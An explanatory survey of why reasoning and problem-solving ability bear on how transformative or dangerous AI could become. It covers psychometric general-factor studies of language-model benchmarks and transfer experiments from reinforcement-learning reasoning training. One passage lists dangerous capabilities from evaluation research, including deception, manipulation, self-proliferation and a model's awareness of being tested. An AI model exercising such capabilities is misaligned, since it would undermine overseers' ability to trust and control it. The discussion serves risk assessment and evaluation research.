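# Why reasoning and problem-solving ability matter for how transformative or dangerous an AI system could become

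## The argument and the terms it uses

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pay particular attention to how well a system reasons and solves problems that are new to it. One argument for doing so has two premises. The breadth premise is that reasoning and novel problem-solving help with most tasks. The necessity premise is that many of the tasks with the largest effects on the world require these abilities. The conclusion is that how well a system reasons and solves new problems is central to judging how much it could change or endanger the world.

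Both premises are somewhat plausible from everyday experience. Someone who reasons well tends to be better at checking a contract, tracing a fault in a program and planning a delivery round, although these jobs have little else in common. Designing a vaccine against a virus that appeared last month takes more than recall, because nobody has written the design down yet. But "reasoning", "problem-solving" and "large effects" are vague terms, and the strength of the argument depends on how one defines them.

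### Reasoning and problem-solving

Reasoning means drawing valid conclusions from given information, usually over several steps. Novel problem-solving means finding a solution to a problem when the system had not already learned that solution or a close match to it. The two often occur together, but not always. An accountant may reason correctly through a routine tax return without meeting a new problem. A child may get a stuck lid off a jar by trying things until one works, which solves a new problem with hardly any reasoning.

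*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes a similar distinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches the whole range of human cognitive abilities.) The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and the executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because each draws on several basic faculties.

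The types of reasoning they list are deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion; induction, which goes from particular cases to a general rule; abduction, which infers the likeliest explanation; analogy; and mathematical calculation. Problem solving involves more steps. The solver has to represent the problem, retrieve relevant knowledge, break the problem into sub-goals, plan a sequence of actions and carry out the plan. A system can therefore reason well and still fail at a problem, for instance because it misread a diagram or lost track of its plan, so a failure is weak evidence of poor reasoning until someone has found out which step went wrong.

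Burnell and colleagues aim to describe what a system accomplishes, not how, yet they also say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. This is awkward because a correct answer reached by reasoning looks the same from the outside as one retrieved from memory. They recommend a practical remedy, which is to test systems on private problems that none of them has seen. They also concede that researchers still have to show empirically how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks, so the taxonomy makes the breadth premise plausible but does not supply the evidence for it.

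Psychologists have long used a related distinction. In 1943 Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, which people use to solve new problems, from crystallised ability, which is the use of what they have already learned. Finding the next shape in an unfamiliar series mainly tests fluid ability, and a vocabulary test mainly tests crystallised ability. Fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while crystallised ability lasts much longer. Burnell and colleagues classify fluid reasoning under problem solving, and most of what Cattell would have called crystallised under memory.

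The distinction is harder to apply to a language model than to a person. A psychologist can be fairly confident that a test-taker has never seen a particular shape puzzle. But a language model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a question that seems new to the person who wrote it may closely resemble something in the training data, and so not be new to the model.

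In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two students get the same mark, one after ten practice exercises and the other after ten thousand, they have equal skill, but the first is more intelligent on Chollet's account. A chess program can beat every human player and still score very low on this measure, because its skill comes from built-in rules or millions of practice games.

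Chollet's distinction weakens the argument in one way and supports it in another. A system's effect on the world depends on its skill, however it acquired that skill. A program that breaks into computer networks because it has had extensive practice does the same damage as one that works out each attack afresh. But practice can't provide skill at tasks that can't be rehearsed, such as making a scientific discovery that has no precedent, and the necessity premise is most convincing for tasks of that sort.

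Since 2024, developers have made rapid progress on both reasoning and problem-solving with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Training starts from an ordinary language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The developer gives it many problems with checkable answers, and for each one the model writes a chain of thought (a string of intermediate steps) and a final answer. A program checks the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI described how the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers, never for good intermediate steps, and long, useful chains of reasoning appeared anyway. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this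 phase cost only about $1 million, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on initial training. Because the method needs a great many graded attempts, it works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check quickly and cheaply, such as formal proofs or programs with tests. By contrast, a robot arm may take several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher, and judging the quality of an edited video is slow and expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, likewise report that these systems have made significant progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions.

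### Transformative AI and dangerous capabilities

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution or larger. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for a grant-making foundation that was deciding what to fund. He described three kinds of AI that would probably qualify:

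- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- AI that can do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

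Scientific research requires novel problem-solving almost by definition, but surveillance may not. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that greatly reduces the labour of interpreting large amounts of data, which it could do by repeating a fairly simple task very many times. He also allowed that a transformative system might lack many human abilities. The necessity premise is therefore limited to "many" high-impact tasks, because a single route to transformation through routine data processing would refute a premise about "all" of them.

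The necessity premise also depends on how high one sets the bar for a "large effect". A lower bar admits more things that need little new thinking, which weakens the premise. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser observed that most readers took Open Philanthropy's definition to mean something much smaller than the foundation intended. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Much of what people call transformative does not meet that standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses AI surveillance that could permanently change the ability of authoritarian governments to suppress dissent, but still ranks such effects far below the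 industrial revolution. It adds that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, through human misuse or the system's own actions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. The paper defines extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

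Shevlane and colleagues do not include reasoning among their nine dangerous capabilities. They deliberately left out many generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, while acknowledging that these could be relevant to the harms. Reasoning seems to be one of these abilities, but two entries on the list depend on it. The entry on weapons includes making scientific discoveries that enable new weapons, and the entry on planning requires plans that carry over to new settings without much trial and error. It is hard to see how a system that reasons badly could do either.

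Reasoning is one ingredient of dangerous capability, so measuring it gives evaluators only indirect evidence of how dangerous a system is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as a way to determine whether a system is close to a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible. Evaluators can rarely observe this directly. They cannot let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as testing whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A score on a mathematics benchmark is even less direct evidence.

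All of this concerns what a system can do. Shevlane and colleagues propose separate tests for its propensity, meaning what it tends to do.

### What follows from each premise

The necessity premise implies only that if a task requires a certain level of reasoning, a system below that level cannot do the task on its own. An assessor can therefore rule out some outcomes when a system's reasoning is weak, but the premise implies nothing about systems whose reasoning is strong. Ruling out an outcome also assumes that the system works alone. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks.

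An ability that is necessary for a task helps in judging AI systems only while they differ in it or fall short in it. Understanding text, for example, is also necessary for most high-impact tasks, but nobody now treats it as the key to judging a new model, because every leading model has it. As more AI systems reason well enough for a given task, their reasoning ability becomes less useful for predicting which of them could carry it out, and other factors matter more.

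The breadth premise is that reasoning helps with most tasks. If this is true, a rise in reasoning ability can improve many other abilities at once, including some that the developer never set out to improve. An assessor who sees a jump in reasoning scores therefore has grounds to retest the system on other abilities where it previously failed. The premise does not establish how large the improvements will be, because reasoning could help with nearly every task but only slightly with most of them.

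Neither premise implies that reasoning alone makes an AI transformative or dangerous, and writers who take the dangers very seriously agree that it doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the severity of the danger also depends on a system's autonomy (how far it acts without a person directing each step), its access to the outside world, its persistence and the safeguards around it, so a more capable AI is not necessarily a more dangerous one. They warn against mistaking exceptional performance on a cognitive task for evidence of a complete path to catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to have drastic effects soon. His definition of "powerful AI" begins with intelligence above that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but also requires the digital tools of a human remote worker, the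 ability to work alone for days or weeks, millions of copies and a speed 10 to 100 times that of a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he attributes the danger to a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the other abilities matter. Suppose a task succeeds only if five independent abilities do: reasoning, knowledge of the field, planning, tool use and keeping track of a long project. The chance of success is the product of the five separate chances. If reasoning succeeds with probability 0.5 and each of the other four with probability 0.9, the task succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 33% of the time. Raising reasoning to 0.9 increases this to 59%.

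Now suppose one of the other four abilities, such as keeping track of a long project, is at 0.2. The same improvement in reasoning then raises success only from 7% to 13%. That is still an increase by a factor of 1.8, but the gain is 6 percentage points instead of 26. Even perfect reasoning would raise success to only 15%. A developer would do far better to leave reasoning at 0.5 and raise the weak ability to 0.9, which brings success back up to 33%. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the others.

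The example also reproduces the necessity premise. With reasoning at zero, the product is zero whatever the other four numbers are.

Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal formula, because different paths to harm have different requirements. A person who misuses a system may need very little autonomy from it, so autonomy can be left out of the calculation for that path. A human helper may also make up for an ability the system lacks. If a competent person takes over the long-term project management with a reliability of 0.9, the chance of success rises from the 13% the system managed alone to 59%.

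These numbers depend most on the assumption that the abilities are independent, and the breadth premise gives a reason to doubt it. If better reasoning also helps a system notice when it has lost its place in a long project, the weak ability will improve along with the strong one. In the last row of the table, the weak ability is assumed to rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

| The other four abilities | Success with reasoning at 0.5 | Success with reasoning at 0.9 |
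|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 33% | 59% |
| Three at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 7% | 13% |
| Three at 0.9, one rising from 0.2 to 0.4 with reasoning | 7% | 26% |

A modest link between two abilities thus roughly triples the gain, from 6 points to 19. How strong such links are in actual AI systems is an empirical question, and answering it requires data on how the systems' abilities vary together. Psychologists use this kind of data to look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for a large share of the differences between test-takers across many tests.

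## Whether one general ability lies behind AI test scores

If reasoning helps with most tasks, an AI system that does well on one kind of test should usually do well on others. Researchers check this by giving many systems many tests and calculating how strongly scores on different tests correlate. The method comes from psychology, where people have argued for more than a century about what the results mean.

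### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. People with stronger verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better memories and stronger spatial skills. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in many populations and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single factor common to all the tests, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

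Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general intelligence, which he called g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: psychometric g, which is the statistical pattern itself, and psychological g, which is a real mental capacity that causes the pattern, such as faster or more efficient processing in the brain.

The evidence for psychometric g is strong. Test batteries that different researchers built independently produce general factors that correlate with each other at above 0.95, and a person's g predicts job performance, education and health. But this pattern does not need a single cause. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that overlap between tests could produce it. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests will then share about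 49 skills and correlate at about 49/70 = 0.7, although none of the skills is general. Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities start out separate but improving one helps improve the others, as when a child who reads well learns more from a science book.

### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is the simplest way to measure how far a set of test scores behaves like a single score. The analyst first standardises each test, so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out the scores are). With k tests, the total variance is therefore k. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so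 on until there are as many components as tests.

With two tests that correlate positively, the components are the sum of the two scores, which measures how well a test-taker does overall, and the difference, which measures whether they do better on one test than on the other. If the correlation is r, the sum has variance 1 + r and the difference has variance 1 − r. At r = 0.6, the sum accounts for 1.6 of the total variance of 2, or 80%.

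The same calculation works for k tests that all correlate with each other at r. Each test gets the weight 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (k − 1)r, and its share of the total is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.875, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5 = 4.5/5 = 90% of the variance. With no correlation, it still accounts for 20%, because the five components have equal shares. As the number of tests grows, the first component's share approaches the correlation r. A large first component therefore reflects a high average correlation and gives no further information about its cause.

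Many studies instead use factor analysis, a closely related method. It assumes that each score combines one or more shared factors with a part specific to that test, including measurement error. Principal component analysis does not separate out that part, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, so quirks of a particular test, such as its answer format, end up in the components. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

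Analysts must also decide how many factors to keep. A common method, called parallel analysis, runs the same calculation on random or shuffled data and keeps only the factors that are larger than chance would produce. Other rules give different answers, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes that the number of factors found alongside the general one depends on the choice of rule as much as on the data.

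### What studies of AI models found

Ilić and Gignac took language models' scores from a public database in March 2024. They cut the sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, then analysed 12 tests of mathematics, reading, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. At that average, models' scores on one test account for about half of the variance in their scores on another (0.73² = 0.53). The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across the tests, well above the figure for humans.

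Part of that gap comes from the tests. A language model can answer thousands of questions, so its scores contain less random error than a person's, and random error lowers correlations. When the researchers used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, which includes spatial puzzles. Yet even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the general factor is probably stronger in these models than in people.

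Later work with newer models gives similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This gap would be much larger if abilities in mathematics and coding had little to do with each other.

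This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its index value passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models link them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is not evidence that there is only one dimension, because it assumes one. It correlates well with most of its component benchmarks (the median is 0.90), but those benchmarks are its inputs, and one of the correlations is only 0.46. A highly specialised model can also have a low index value despite being very good in its own field.

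Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied component analysis directly to the data behind the index and found a weaker result. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The benchmarks listed as contributing most to it all had positive weights of similar size, as one would expect of a general factor. The analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores with estimates.

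#### One factor or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, meaning the prediction of the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%). The reasoning factor correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but only at 0.22 with language modelling, and the sample was too small to distinguish the lower correlation from zero. Models that had been through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which would not be expected if the two were a single ability.

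But the reasoning factor needs to be treated with caution. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, on a scale where the average is 0, while the next-best model scored 1.04 and 23 of the 29 models scored below 0. The factor therefore depends heavily on whatever set those two models apart. It includes mathematics and pattern puzzles, as one would expect, but also a test of spotting toxic comments. Two tests of deductive reasoning are only weakly related to it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor, although a second method that copes better with small samples also gave three factors.

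The finding of three correlated factors is also easier to reconcile with a general factor than it seems, because the same scores can be described by either three correlated factors or one large component. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a first principal component would account for about 58% of the variance.

Kearns shows more clearly how much the analyst's choices matter. The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 groups of difficult questions, ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the AI models' size, and so built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then split into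 factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Size had little to do with the split, since the three largest factors were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when the analysis used the curve but no information about size.

#### The general factor over time

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as developers have changed their methods. The full dataset covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Nineteen models have scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

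When Krakauer dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period separately, the share fell from 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, to 80% for seven models from the following six months, and to 64% for four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that developers first followed the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. The new models were especially good at problems where a long search for the answer helps, and less exceptional at recalling facts.

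The 64% figure is weak evidence. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The earlier fall is a little better supported, because the first component's share on all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. That fall also began before reasoning models arrived, so they can't be its only cause.

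Saturation could explain some of the fall. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the differences between them are largely noise, which does not correlate with scores on other tests. Krakauer notes that a saturated benchmark is useless for this kind of analysis. Leading models were close to the ceiling on several of these benchmarks by late 2024.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
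|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors: 33%, 31%, 17% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | One dominant factor, 72% of shared variance; three large ones with an S-shaped curve |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | General factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component, 90% |
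| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | Principal components | First component, about 50% |

### Why the general factor need not be reasoning

According to these studies, a model that scores high on reasoning tests will probably score high on other tests too. An assessor can use reasoning scores to predict the other scores without knowing what causes the correlation. The breadth premise is the stronger claim that reasoning itself helps with the other tasks, but several other things could make the scores rise together.

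The most obvious alternative explanation for the correlations is time. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Similarly, a language model from 2019 does badly on almost every test and one from 2025 does well on almost every test, so a dataset that includes both will show high correlations. Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark score rises with release date and removed that trend. The first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were good for their date on one test were still usually good for their date on the others, so time does not fully explain the general factor.

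Model size has a similar effect. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted, the average correlation between question groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This effect is less clearly a distortion. If larger models score better because they have more general ability, removing the effect of size also removes some of the ability the researcher wanted to measure. The same objection applies to removing the time trend.

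Other common causes are harder to remove. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more from that text will know more history and more chemistry. Developers also work on many skills between releases, and they know which benchmarks buyers and journalists will look at. A company that hires one team to improve coding and another to improve medical answers will release a model better at both, even if neither team's work helped the other.

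#### Achievement or fluid ability

The general factor could also reflect what models have learned, not how well they handle new problems. Ilić and Gignac raise this possibility and use the word "achievement" for such learning, which is close to what Cattell called crystallised ability. They give the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that this did not show intelligence, because IBM had designed Watson for the show and it would probably have done poorly on reasoning tasks. Ilić and Gignac mention a view that the evidence for achievement is stronger than the evidence for intelligence, but they leave the question open, although Krakauer credits them with a firmer conclusion.

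The researchers expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, including fluid reasoning, but found only a combined factor for knowledge and reading. This could mean that fluid reasoning is the same thing as the general factor in language models, or that the tests could not detect it. The second explanation is quite likely, because two of the three fluid reasoning tests consisted of school mathematics, and the third involved identifying the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog.

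Haznitrama and colleagues used a better measure. In Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out the missing one. The researchers gave an image version to ten leading models. The scores had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). For the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, the two tests were highly correlated (0.87). This suggests that a model's average on standard benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it finds a new visual pattern. The sample is very small, though, and these models generally did worse with images than with text, so poor vision may explain part of the result. However, a combined score from Raven's matrices and two other psychological tests, one of tracking locations and one of noticing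 when a rule changes, had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average.

Studies disagree about how closely mathematics is related to general ability. In the data of Ilić and Gignac, a mix of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions was the best single indicator of the general factor. They suggest that answering such questions well requires being precise and correcting errors over several steps, which would help with many other tasks. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most school and university subjects lie close to general ability, while mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly. If the general factor were mainly step-by-step quantitative reasoning, mathematics and physics should be among the subjects closest to it.

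There are also hints of a separate reasoning ability beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the five core benchmarks, Krakauer found that competition mathematics and advanced science were still correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53). Most of the other correlations were negative, which Krakauer reads as trade-offs between abilities, but the method itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains of each model's scores adds up to about zero, so a model with an above-average remainder on one test must have below-average remainders on others. The average correlation will then be around −0.25 for any set of models, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The correlation between the two hardest reasoning benchmarks is more interesting, but it is based on 19 models, and parallel analysis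 did not support a second component.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers have the money to work on all of them.

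AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

In the deep world, a jump in reasoning scores would come with gains in untrained skills, including dangerous ones that a responsible developer would never train for. In the contingent world, the jump would mainly reflect the developer's investment in reasoning, and skills outside the training programme would lag behind. Progress could still be broad and fast there, but each improvement would require more data and computing power.

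Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models with high values are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values all belonged to Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only just larger than chance would produce, and Epoch AI does not put much weight on it. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because a company in the deep world would have less need for separate training material for each industry. This evidence is not decisive either, because material from one industry might also improve a model's performance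 in others.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, and checking whether their scores correlate with the general factor. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation, because no developer would have prepared for the test. However, outsiders can't be sure what a model saw in training. There is also a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than those on which they do as well as expected. A more direct approach is to train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change. This compares the same model before and after the extra training, so differences in release date, size or original training data can't explain the result.

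## Whether training in reasoning improves other skills

In a transfer experiment, researchers test a model on several domains, such as mathematics, science and logic puzzles, train a copy of it on one of them, and then repeat all the tests. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and "base" means that it has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers trained four copies, each on 5,000 problems from one domain. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

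| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, and logic training raised them almost as much as mathematics training did. The logic test consists of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on such puzzles raised accuracy from 21% to 98%, but no other training, including mathematics, raised it above 33%.

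### Why the training needs cheap checking

Most transfer experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

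Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it can learn only from problems it already solves sometimes but not always.

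Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had their models write 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every training step, or 8,192 answers to grade. Programs could grade the mathematics and code, but science answers can be worded in many ways, so the researchers used a small language model to grade them. Because this grader and the science questions were less reliable, they discarded 89% of the science questions that had passed their earlier filters. Difficulties like this are a large part of why researchers train so much on mathematics and code.

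### New abilities or existing ones

Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern as in the table, across six domains and in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science when they were trained on other domains. They improved little at logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) unless they were trained on them directly. Training on other domains also helped less on hard tests than on easy ones. It readily improved basic programming, but helped much less with AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and hardly at all with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

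They suggest that the Qwen models had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science from their initial training data, so reinforcement learning on almost any problem can draw out those abilities, whereas less familiar tasks require the model to learn something new. Giving the original model many attempts at each problem is one way to check this. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model was as likely to find a right answer as a copy trained on all six domains, so the training had mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. On logic-grid puzzles, such as working out from clues who lives in which house, the trained copy could solve puzzles that the original could not. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original on AIME as well, so larger models may learn more from this training.

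Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found further evidence that the mathematical ability was already in the base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A reward model, a second model trained on human preferences, scored the responses without seeing reference answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for a copy trained on mathematics problems with checked answers. The reward model may have favoured sound reasoning in general, but the chat-trained copy can't have learned much new mathematics.

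Some of the measured gains come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A base model can work out the right answer but write it in a form that the grading program does not recognise. Yang and colleagues' copies began at about 40% on MATH500, although Yin and colleagues measured 72% for the same untrained model. Much of the gain of 18 to 26 points in the table is therefore probably due to learning how to present an answer. The science scores also suggest this. Guessing on that multiple-choice test would give 25%, but the copies started at about 10%, and mathematics training raised the score only to 20%. Yin and colleagues counted reasoning errors separately from formatting errors and found that reasoning errors fell by 5 to 7 points, which is a real gain but far smaller than the table suggests.

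Formatting problems can also make a model appear to lose a skill. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its average coding score fell from 67% to 30%, but the score of a version that had already learned to follow instructions fell only from 73% to 71%. The first model may have lost the habit of writing code in the expected form more than the ability to program, although the researchers suggest that mathematics and coding require different kinds of reasoning.

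The widest transfer among small models comes from *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 100 programs that generate new problems, so that a model can't succeed by memorising a fixed set. After training on algorithmic tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, even though it remained poor at the games. It seems unlikely to have learned algebra from games it could barely play, so this too looks like drawing out an existing ability. The starting model also made a large difference. Training on generated mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points, but a Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1.

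### Transfer to more distant subjects

Algebra and algorithms are fairly close to each other. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains also reach more distant subjects, such as law, finance and medicine. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose 2.9 points in the domains used for training and fell 3.2 points elsewhere. But these averages depend on a few extreme cases. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training domains and one gained 24. Without those four, the average change is −0.5 points in the training domains and −0.3 elsewhere, so the comparison gives little evidence of a difference between the two.

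A controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues is more informative. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Mathematics training improved coding, but training on either mathematics or coding made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions. They attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since mathematics and programming proceed in definite logical steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects also got worse at them.

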